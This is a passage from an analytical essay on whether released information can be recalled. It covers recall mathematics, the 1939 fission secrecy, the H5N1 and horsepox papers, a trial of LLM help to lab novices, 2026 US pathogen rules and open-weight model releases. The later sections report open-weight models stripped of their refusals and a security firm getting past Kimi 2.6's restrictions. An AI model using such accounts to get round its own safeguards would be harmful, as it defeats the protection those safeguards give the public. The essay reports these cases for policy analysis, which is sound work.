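| 10 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 10 |

Repairing 99% of a batch of faulty cars removes most of the danger, because every repair takes one dangerous car off the road. A recall of information is different because anyone with a surviving copy can replace all the others in an afternoon. For a 50% chance of recalling all 1,000 copies of a file, the probability q of recalling each one would have to be about 0.9993. With a million copies, the chance of missing any particular one would have to be below about seven in ten million.

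Delay makes it harder to recall every copy. If people double the number of copies every day, a single file becomes 128 copies after a week. If the chance of recalling each copy is independent and q is 0.99, the chance of recalling all of them is 28%. After ten days there are 1,024 copies and almost no chance of recalling them all.

The model assumes that whether one copy is deleted is independent of whether any other is. This is too pessimistic when one company stores many of the copies. If all 1,000 are on its servers and there is a 99% chance that it will delete them when asked, the recall has a 0.99 chance of success instead of 0.00004. If the company has 990 and ten strangers have one each, the chance is 0.99 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The chance of success depends on how many separate people or organisations have to act, which may be far smaller than the number of copies.

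The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, runs the Wayback Machine, a public collection of saved web pages. WS-DL's *The Wayback Machine is now much larger* (2025), a post by a research group that studies web archives, describes this collection as larger than all other web archives combined. Someone who wanted an old page removed from the world's archives would often have to persuade only the Internet Archive, but it cannot delete copies that readers have saved on their own machines.

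The model overestimates the chance of a full recall when some holders want to keep their copies more than others do. If 999 holders don't care and will certainly delete the file, but one collector has only a 10% chance of losing it, the average q is 0.9991. The formula then gives a 41% chance of success, but the true chance is 10%. As long as the individual chances are independent, using their average overstates the chance of a full recall whenever they differ. A recall therefore depends mainly on the most determined holder, who is also likely to be the person the guardian most wants to reach.

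### Possibility, method and tool

A release also leaves traces outside files. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The paper classifies these hazards by their effects, such as making an enemy stronger, and by how the information passes between people. Three of the six types in the second classification matter most for a recall. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal microbe or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public that a dangerous person might have overlooked.

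These types help separate three things a release may make public: the fact that something is possible, the method for doing it, and a working tool that does it. One release often includes all three, but a recall can retrieve some of them far more completely than others.

The fact that something is possible counts as an idea in Bostrom's sense, and it may fit into one sentence. He notes that merely demonstrating a nuclear bomb gave other countries valuable information, because they then knew that the effort could succeed. Deleting files would not remove this knowledge. Everyone who had heard the news would have to forget it or come to believe it was false, and an official denial might persuade nobody. A visible attempt at recall can even confirm the news. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable and put more work into it.

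The method can be partly withdrawn, depending on its length and who has read it. A reader remembers a one-line trick after the paper is gone. Few people could memorize a genetic sequence thousands of letters long, so if every written copy were destroyed, most readers would lose the details but remember the outline. A trained reader may be able to reconstruct the missing details, while a reader without the practical skill may never have been able to use the method.

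A working tool is in principle the easiest of the three to recall. Bostrom's typology has no separate category for it. It is data, like a blueprint, but a program also does the work for someone who doesn't understand how it functions. Nobody can memorise a program made of billions of numbers, so if searchers destroyed every copy, its users would lose the ability it gave them. This would only partly restore the earlier situation, because they would still know that such a tool can exist and roughly what it could do, which would help anyone trying to build another.

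Attention is different again, because it can fade without any recall. An old paper that briefly became famous may return to obscurity once people move on, but asking libraries to remove it would bring the attention back.

### Drawing balls from an urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom puts down to luck. He adds that humanity has become good at taking balls out but cannot put them back, because a technology cannot be un-invented.

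He illustrates this with an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who in reality conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers the method and wants to keep it secret. Few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he explains why, but explaining would spread the secret. A government ban on nuclear physics would lead excluded students to guess at the reason, some of them correctly. Spies, careless employees and foreign scientists would also make the secret known. Even after a collapse of civilisation, survivors would pass on the knowledge, or physicists would rediscover it once research resumed.

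Szilard's dilemma applies to anyone who organises a recall. Searchers need to know what to look for, but the more exactly a notice describes it, the more the notice reveals. A digital fingerprint can solve this for exact copies of a file, because a computer can match the fingerprint without anyone seeing the contents. It doesn't help with a paraphrase or a drawing on a blackboard.

Bostrom's urn is a less exact picture of a release than it seems, because drawing a ball gives it to everybody at once. In the story, Szilard draws the ball when he makes his discovery, but only he knows the secret then, and if he died that evening it would be lost until somebody else found it. The release, which is the irreversible step for a guardian, comes later, when Szilard tells people he cannot control. Bostrom would answer that rediscovery makes the interval short. That may be true of a trick with glass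 and a battery, but it need not hold for every secret, because it depends on how easy the secret is to find.

Permanent knowledge also need not bring permanent danger. Bostrom says that a vulnerability opens when people discover how to do the damage and closes if they develop an affordable protection or lose the technology needed to cause it. Knowledge of the nuclear chain reaction has been public for generations, yet only nine states had nuclear weapons when he wrote, because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are hard to make. The harm outsiders can do depends on much besides what they know, so the next generation may still be able to control the uranium even if it can't make the knowledge secret again.

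### A message to another star

Some releases are physically impossible to recall. Suppose astronomers beam a description of humanity at a star 50 light years away and regret it a day later. By then the signal has travelled about 26 billion kilometres, and nothing they send can overtake it because it moves at the speed of light. Its q in the recall model is therefore 0, even if there is only one copy and erasing it would take almost no effort.

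One argument against sending such messages is based on option value. A message might reveal something crucial or fix an impression of humanity before people had decided how to approach a first meeting. The astronomers could send a correction, but it would arrive after the original and would not remove it.

The message meets the test for informational irreversibility, although no outsider will ever learn anything from it if nobody lives near the star. Likewise, nobody learns anything from a publicly posted file that is never opened. A guardian has to decide before the launch or the upload, when it cannot know who will receive the information. Its definition of irreversibility should therefore depend on whether the sender could still prevent outsiders from receiving the information, since whether they actually receive it affects only the harm.

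### Sixteen bytes

In most releases the copies stay on Earth, within reach of courts and police, and their number depends on what people do. In February 2007 an internet forum user published a key to AACS, the system that stopped people from copying HD DVD and Blu-ray films. The key was a 16-byte number, short enough to write on a hand. In April the system's licensing organisation began sending legal notices to websites that displayed it. On 1 May it wrote to Digg, a site where users voted for news stories, and Digg removed the articles and closed the accounts of people who kept posting the number.

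Digg's users responded by filling the site's front page with the key. Digg's founder gave in and announced that the company would stop deleting it, whatever the consequences. A web search the morning after the letter found nearly 300,000 results, rising to close to 700,000 pages by the end of the week. People printed the number on T-shirts, sang it and had it tattooed on their bodies. A programmer put a copy into the Linux operating system, where it stayed until another programmer removed it during a routine clean-up in 2024.

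In the recall model, the attempt at recall raised N and lowered q. It also shows that a host is a single point of control only if it can keep the material down. Digg controlled its servers and cooperated at first, but it gave in to its users, who could repost the number in any form they liked.

The licensing organisation had more success when it changed the key for later discs, which meant the published one worked only on older films. This limited the harm for a short time, but it did not make the old key secret again. An anonymous commenter published the new key on 23 May, around the time the first discs that used it were due in the shops.

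The AACS case is strong evidence that a recall can backfire, but weak evidence of how often that happens. The number was short, and posting it was an easy way to annoy the film industry. Someone with a dangerous laboratory method would have less reason to spread it, and its readers might see good reason to help contain it. There is also a selection effect, because failed attempts at suppression make secrets famous, while nobody can count the secrets that their owners recovered quietly. Bostrom's example, *Spycatcher*, a dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it, comes from the same biased sample.

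### Pages that disappear

Much of what people put online still disappears even when nobody tries to suppress it. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving (2026)* begins with the website of a Pakistani embassy school in Tehran. Within about two years of leaving, a former pupil found that changes there had altered the visible record of what the school had been. The paper attributes such losses to a society that treats saving copies as an exceptional task instead of part of running a website.

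*When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024), a Pew Research Center study, checked almost a million web pages that had existed at some time between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023 a quarter were gone, including 38% of the pages from 2013 and 8% of those from 2023. Most of the missing pages had been on sites that still worked. Turnover looks even faster on German university websites, where *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) puts it at about 27% of addresses a year. At that rate only 4% of addresses would last ten years. But an address can also stop working because the university has moved the page, so this figure is weaker evidence about whether the text still exists.

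Copies of a web page can survive after its address stops working. Chapekis and colleagues drew their sample from Common Crawl, an archive that saves copies of web pages, so Common Crawl had already copied every page they found missing. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) calls a dead page "rescued" if a web archive has a copy and "vanished" if none does. In *Lost, But Preserved* (2025), Sawood Alam reports that the Wayback Machine can restore 38% of the dead pages from 2013, which reduces the share of that year's pages that are lost from 38% to about 24%. Specialised collections do better. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) found saved snapshots for 680 of 824 defunct research repositories, although a snapshot may not contain every paper the repository held.

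Most pages that vanish are ones that nobody tried to keep, whereas a hazardous release matters because somebody wants it. In the recall model, if neglect alone gives each copy a 38% chance of disappearing within ten years, as it did for the pages from 2013, the chance that ten independent copies all disappear in that time is about 0.006%. Over a century at the same rate, the chance rises to about 92%, provided that nobody makes a new copy.

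The century figure is only illustrative, since the survey covered a single decade and the losses were steepest at the start. But a long reflection would last for centuries, and over that time even public information survives only if people keep copying it. Informational irreversibility is therefore relative to a time span, like the flooding behind a dam that will eventually crumble. The information may be forgotten once everyone has lost interest in it, but a guardian cannot count on this while even one person wants to preserve it.

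## Publishing hazardous knowledge

Several times in the past century, scientists have had to decide whether to publish a result or keep it from outsiders. A guardian with a veto over releases would take over such decisions. In the best-documented cases, the people who wanted to withhold information had little legal power and relied mostly on persuasion, so these cases also give some idea of what a veto would add.

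### Fission, 1939–40

The real Leo Szilard faced a version of the dilemma that Bostrom invented for him. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart reconstructs it from letters, cables and interviews. In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough further neutrons, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would be possible. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on the question secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris, that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. No cable had come by mid-March, when Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

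Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing. The Columbia group sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the editor to delay printing. Szilard's circle proposed a wider agreement. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record who had made each discovery first but not print the papers until the danger had passed. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a group in Washington supported the plan. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts, but went along with the plan.

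Joliot refused in early April. He believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. He also doubted that every laboratory would keep the agreement, and a team that lost the credit might lose its funding too. A news report had wrongly credited an American group with his team's discovery, so the secret already seemed to be out. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history, instead attributes his refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* that had been sent in before all the Americans joined the agreement. On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries then started official research programmes.

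The second attempt went better. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design. That spring, Columbia's senior physicist persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that a common material would work in a reactor. German scientists later got this measurement wrong, gave up on the material and depended on a much rarer one that they never had enough of. Szilard also persuaded a Princeton physicist to delay a paper that pointed to the easiest route to a bomb, although its author had not realised this. In June a closely related result from Berkeley was published because the two physicists who found it hadn't seen the connection to a bomb either.

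Protests over the Berkeley paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, set up a voluntary committee that read papers on fission before journals printed them. It approved harmless papers and circulated the rest to a few people, promising to publish them later under their original dates. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement. Bernstein writes in *Secrets* that when researchers in California discovered plutonium that December, they still sent letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details were not published until after the war.

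Breit's scheme was effectively a hold, and the promise of credit meant that authors lost much less by waiting. It also had unusual advantages, since few laboratories could do the work, nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, and France was falling to the German army. Weart says only that publishing the reactor measurement might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. That caution seems about right, because the German programme had other troubles.

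### Bird flu and horsepox

In September 2011, virologists announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets (Suk, Vogel and Ozin, *Dual-Use Life Science Research and Biosecurity in the 21st Century*). Ferrets catch influenza much as people do, and H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin sent a related one to *Nature*.

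The US government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. Six years earlier the board had unanimously recommended full publication of work reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus in the laboratory, NTI reports. In December 2011 it asked both journals to print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Researchers with a good reason to see the details would get them privately, but officials found no workable way to arrange this. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) favoured full publication after a delay. At the end of March the board read revised manuscripts and reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. It now thought that the papers would not immediately enable misuse and that the details could help health officials watch for dangerous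 changes in wild viruses. The Dutch government, which had required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his paper abroad, granted one in April. Both papers were published by the end of June.

The board could reverse itself only because it had first advised the journals to withhold the method. The delay was only partial, because Fouchier had described the work at a conference and reviewers and board members had read the full papers. Redaction would have kept the method from the public, but not the news that it worked. Nobody is known to have misused the papers since, but this is weak evidence about the risk because few people have tried to make biological weapons at all.

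In the same week as the reversal, the US government introduced reviews of research on 15 dangerous agents and toxins. Aftergood's *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research* (2012) notes that officials could respond to a risky project by classifying it or ending its funding. Five years later there was still no agreement on when to limit publication, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017).

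No such board took part in the horsepox decision. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that had apparently died out in nature. A team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta, funded by a drug company, rebuilt the virus from synthetic DNA as a step towards a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics feared that the paper would help someone rebuild smallpox, a disease that vaccination had eradicated. Evans told a WHO committee about the work in 2016, and the press reported it in July 2017. Two leading journals rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after its own committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. The synthesis had been public knowledge for months by then, so the editors were deciding only whether to release the method. Evans thought the world had to accept that such work was possible and plan for it.

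### A warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody had yet made. These organisms would consist of mirror images of the molecules found in all known life. Immune systems and natural predators recognise molecules partly by their shape, so the group feared that mirror bacteria could evade both and spread. Some of its members had hoped to create mirror life themselves. The group thought mirror life was at least a decade away, and asked researchers not to make it and funders not to pay for it unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe.

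The group published to prevent anyone from building mirror bacteria, but a warning also draws attention to the danger. The scientists' choice makes sense if the only people close to building the organism are well-meaning researchers who will listen. A malicious reader in 2024 learned of a weapon that the best laboratories could not yet build. The case is awkward for a guardian because the warning, too, is impossible to recall. A rule against every release that outsiders might use to do harm would have blocked it, and the people most likely to build mirror bacteria by mistake would have kept working towards them.

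### Twenty laboratories

Szilard's first agreement needed every laboratory to stay silent, so one refusal ended it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this happens even when everybody means well. Suppose several groups can each take a step that would affect all of them, and each judges honestly, but with some error, whether it would be good for the world. The step goes ahead if only the most optimistic group favours it, so it happens more often than it should.

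Suppose, for example, that 20 groups have the same finding, that publishing it would do more harm than good, and that each group has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

With five groups the chance would be 23%, and with 50 it would be 92%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, each of the 20 groups could err only about once in 390 such decisions. In *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, Armstrong (2016) compares the problem to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. The horsepox paper shows how the same thing can happen with journals, since an author turned down by two editors can go to a third.

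The 64% figure assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same expert or review article, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance falls towards 5%. Joliot's refusal isn't a clear example either, because he had fair reasons to think a bomb was distant, and Fermi and Bohr largely agreed with him.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a principle of conformity, under which a group gives weight to what the others think before it acts alone. History partly supports their critics. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* quotes the original paper's concession that past experience does not clearly support the principle, and science owes a great deal to people who published what their colleagues would have suppressed. But most of those people risked only being wrong in public, where others could correct them. The case for deferring to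 colleagues is much stronger when a mistaken release would give people a working method that nobody can take back.

A guardian would add one check to the 20 groups' separate decisions. If it ruled once on the finding, with an independent 5% chance of wrongly allowing publication, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 64% to about 3%. A useful finding held by 20 groups is almost certain to appear if each is free to publish, but a guardian might wrongly block 5% of such findings. If 20 guardians each had a veto and a 5% chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one would wrongly block a useful finding would rise to 64%.

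### Lead time

People who publish dangerous knowledge often say that others would soon have found it anyway. This is a claim about lead time, or how long the knowledge would have stayed unavailable if they had not published it. If the lead time is short, publication may only make the knowledge available slightly sooner.

Lead time varied widely within fission research. Joliot's first paper had a lead time of days at most if the Columbia group was going to publish, and much longer if it was not. By Weart's account, scientists in America, France, Germany and the Soviet Union each worked out between June 1939 and February 1940 that a reactor was possible, and none of them had published it. Keeping that general idea secret therefore gained little. The measurement that Fermi withheld had a far longer lead time, because the Germans got it wrong.

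After the war, many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb argued that there was "no secret to be kept". According to Physics Today, they thought Soviet physicists were just as capable of discovering how nature works, so secrecy could slow another country only slightly and would have serious drawbacks. This argument is persuasive for laws of nature, which anyone with the right equipment can find, but less so for a particular design or a shortcut found by luck.

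Lead time also depends on what others decide. If each of 20 laboratories publishes because it expects another to do so, each paper makes little difference by itself, but the finding might have stayed unknown for years if all 20 had kept silent. A guardian that could bind all of them should therefore estimate how long its veto would keep the finding unavailable. A single author can bind nobody else, so withholding one paper will often delay the finding for less time.

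The date a method becomes public can matter a great deal, even if it would become public eventually. Suppose a defence against the method takes ten years to build, and others will discover the method in two years regardless. In each year that the method is public and the defence is not ready, there is a 1% chance that somebody uses the method to cause an irreversible catastrophe.

| What happens | Years without a defence | Chance of catastrophe |
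|---|---|---|
| Publication now | 10 | 9.6% |
| Two-year delay, with work on the defence | 8 | 7.7% |
| Two-year delay, with no work on the defence | 10 | 9.6% |

The delay lowers the risk only if someone uses it to prepare defenses. Defenders must also know enough about the method to do so, which is why the influenza board first wanted to share the details with selected researchers. The table leaves out any danger that exists without publication, such as a wild flu virus evolving the same changes. Where that danger is large, publishing early may be safer.

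Any change in when knowledge spreads is irreversible in the trivial sense that lost time never comes back. It matters to a guardian only when something happens in the interval that later events cannot put right, such as an attack before the defence is ready or a war whose winner shapes the institutions of the next century. In 1940, delaying the spread of knowledge about reactors by a year or two could have affected who first had a bomb, whereas in a peaceful decade the same delay might have changed little except some people's careers.

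### Knowledge without skill

In a 1995 paper on nuclear weapons, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi challenged the assumption, made so far in this argument, that any reader can use a published method. The American bomb designers they interviewed relied on tacit knowledge, which is skill and judgement that they had picked up from practice and older colleagues and could not fully write down. The spread of the bomb also suggested that tacit knowledge mattered. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs but did not test their own until 1949, and Britain, which had sent scientists to work on the American project, did not test one until 1952.

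MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and the last designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense be "uninvented". A country that wanted them again would have to come closer to reinventing them than to copying them. This limits Bostrom's claim that inventions can't be undone. People would still have the papers but would lose much of the ability to build the weapons, perhaps within a generation. The time Britain and the Soviet Union took to build the bomb is weaker evidence for this than it looks, though, because both countries also needed time to produce the plutonium. A determined state that knew the bomb was possible could rebuild the skill, probably within years.

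Biology seems to depend on skill at least as much. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, points out that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades. But even measuring small amounts of liquid can take a student more than 50 attempts to get right, and biologists learn mainly by making mistakes under expert supervision. On this view, publication adds little to what an untrained person can do.

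Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the simplest ways of misusing biology need only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not rely on inexperience to keep people safe. The two positions are largely compatible, because the need for an obscure skill can protect against difficult methods without protecting against easy ones.

### Novices in a laboratory

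*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how far written help takes a beginner. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI tools and 77 to use the internet and large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the developers' filters against dangerous biological questions turned off. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, with safety training but no instruction in the work itself. Their five tasks resembled stages in producing a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus used was harmless.

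The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, the easiest core task, compared with 55.3% in the other group. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

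The trial is weak evidence that language models make no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. As Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains, one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. The tasks were also separate and partly simplified, and participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the observed rates overstate how many of them could complete a real project alone.

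The result for the internet group bears more directly on publication. With only public information and at most 156 hours in a laboratory, about one beginner in fifteen completed the core tasks. Published knowledge was clearly not enough for most of them, but it was not worthless. If thousands of people had the equipment and patience to try, a success rate of a few per cent would not be very reassuring.

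Language models also did much better on tests by themselves than beginners did with their help. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a similar test in which novices with a model's help scored 28%, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%.

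Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) later read the trial participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* reports that the 2025 models often gave wrong answers, such as recommending the wrong materials. This suggests that missing hand skills were only part of the reason for the low success rate. The paper also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice, but it is still unclear whether this would lead to more successes at the bench, because there seems to be no comparable laboratory trial with those models.

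### The rules in 2026

American policy now restricts experiments much more than papers. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the consequences for society could be serious. One of the seven is reconstructing an extinct agent, and a footnote extends the ban to creating mirror organisms. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and reads it as prohibiting both experiments like those on H5N1 and the revival of the 1918 virus. Projects that might cross into banned research need a recommendation from a new independent review body. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

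The provisions on publication are mostly advice. Editors who receive a worrying manuscript "could consider" stricter review, and authors should describe their precautions if the journal asks for them. Funders can make control of information a condition of a grant, but institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security. The policy's definition of serious consequences mentions an information hazard but does not explain how to judge one. ASPR's summary page of the same title (2026) adds that the government does not intend to impede the publication of basic or applied research.

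A guardian limited to irreversible actions would do almost the reverse. It might have to allow an experiment whose results stayed in the laboratory, but would step in when the team submitted its paper. The American approach has the advantage that there is no secret to keep if nobody does the experiment. But it applies only where there is federal money. The funding ban would not have stopped the horsepox team, which had a private sponsor and worked in Canada. According to the policy, a ban on privately funded work would need legislation. The policy also does not cover purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved.

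Some scientists who favour tighter rules still fear that the new rules' vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Much of the detail depends on guidance that agencies had up to 180 days to issue, a deadline that falls in January 2027. An earlier suspension of funding for risky pathogen research remains in force until the new system is running.

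Restrictions on the biological data that developers use to train AI models were still mostly proposals in 2026. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes a framework that would leave most data open and protect only the small portion that materially increases the potential for misuse, much as hospitals protect sensitive health records. The National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that two bills introduced in Congress in September would have federal officials protect systems that hold genetic data against malicious actors. The bills concern the security of these systems more than who may publish a sequence.

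Controls on synthetic DNA apply later, when a reader of published research tries to turn a sequence into material. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) reported on 2 October that American suppliers would soon have to screen orders for what a sequence does, not only for its resemblance to something on a government list. The promised guidance had not yet appeared. Like controls on uranium, screening can stop a dangerous project even after the paper is public, provided that the builder has to buy the material from a supplier that screens.

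## Releasing open model weights

Model weights are a working tool, so using them usually takes less skill than applying a published method. A developer that publishes weights gives up the control over access, monitoring, updates and shutdown that it would have if it hosted the model on its own machines.

### Access, monitoring and updates

After a developer publishes the weights, its only remaining control over access is the licence, which sets the legal terms of use, and this can achieve little. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose licence forbade military use of its open-weight models. People in China allegedly used them for this anyway.

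A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to monitor how people use it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the AI company keeps customers' data from its model Fable 5 for 30 days so that staff can detect and study attempts to get around the safeguards. An open-weight model can run on a computer with no internet connection, where its developer cannot see what people ask it. NPR describes this situation in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

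The developer can still publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. In 2026 the security company Mindgard spent a week getting past the restrictions on Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Mindgard told Moonshot about the weakness and received no answer. Even a quick fix would have protected only the people who chose to download it, and an attacker would have kept the old file.

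### Nineteen days in June

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly a developer can switch off a hosted model. On 9 June Anthropic had released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

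Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get past some of Fable's safeguards, a flaw Anthropic considered minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including one with open weights, found the same software vulnerabilities in the company's tests. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also leads to more refusals of harmless requests. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls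 on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic also promised to look for security risks and report malicious activity. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable's users regained access the next day, 19 days after losing it.

The officials' order either removed a real danger overnight or needlessly took a product away from many people for less than three weeks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, but the order was reversible whether or not the officials were right.

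After the shutdown, customers still had the code and advice the models had already given them. Another developer can train its own model on a hosted model's answers, a practice called distillation, and the company hosting the original cannot switch the new model off. A shutdown also would not disable any copies of the weights that thieves had already made. Hosting therefore makes a release only partly reversible, and only while the company keeps the weights secure.

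Lawfare describes the order as the first American export control on an AI model itself, rather than on the chips used to train it. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. Lawfare sees the release as a response to the order. Z.ai must have started building the model earlier, but its advertised claim was fair, because no government could later cut off GLM-5.2's users the way Washington had just cut off Fable's.

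### Models withdrawn after their weights were public

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the weights where anyone could download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them and building new models from them.

In April 2024 a research team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day, because the team had skipped a required test for offensive output. Other people had already saved the files and soon reposted them. Few recalls could start from a better position, since Microsoft's team owned the model, controlled the download page and noticed the mistake almost at once. But like the AACS key, the model was not especially dangerous, so people who held copies had little reason to help with the recall.

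Nobody can roll back an open release, but stopping downloads can slow its spread, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The developer can also offer a safer replacement that makes the old model obsolete. Ordinary users may switch to it, but someone who wants the unsafe version has no reason to.

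Authorities have a little more control over the use of a very large model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the file is 2.8 terabytes, far too large for an ordinary laptop to run. Many users therefore depend on companies that run the model for them, and a government could order those companies to stop. But the file fits on a single hard disk, so people who can't run it today can store it until suitable computers become cheaper.

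### Safeguards that users can remove

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and those who host their models usually add separate filters that check questions and answers. Someone with the weights can run the model without the filters and alter it until it stops refusing. NPR found that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, listed over 6,000 models that people had altered using one method of removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News later counted more than 8,000.

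Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this once took a senior specialist at a leading laboratory, and that anyone with a laptop costing about $400 could now do it. Peter Garraghan of Mindgard told CBS that every open-weight model has a version without its refusals. Both men sell protection against such threats, but the number of listings supports their claims.

The counts are much weaker evidence of harm. One original model may account for many of the listings, and a listing does not show how many people use the model or why. Schwartz and others mention legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. NPR's evidence of misuse was mostly anecdotal, including a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an "uncensored" model about explosives. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues reported that they had seen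 no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but they warned against treating this as evidence of safety while the models keep improving.

A guardian would have to judge an open model by what it can do after someone has removed its refusals. This test is stricter than the one for a hosted model, but most releases may still pass, because a model without dangerous knowledge is harmless even if it answers every question.

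### Filtering the training data

The UK AI Security Institute's researchers rate two precautions as especially important before an open release. One is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The other is to give auditors full access to the weights.

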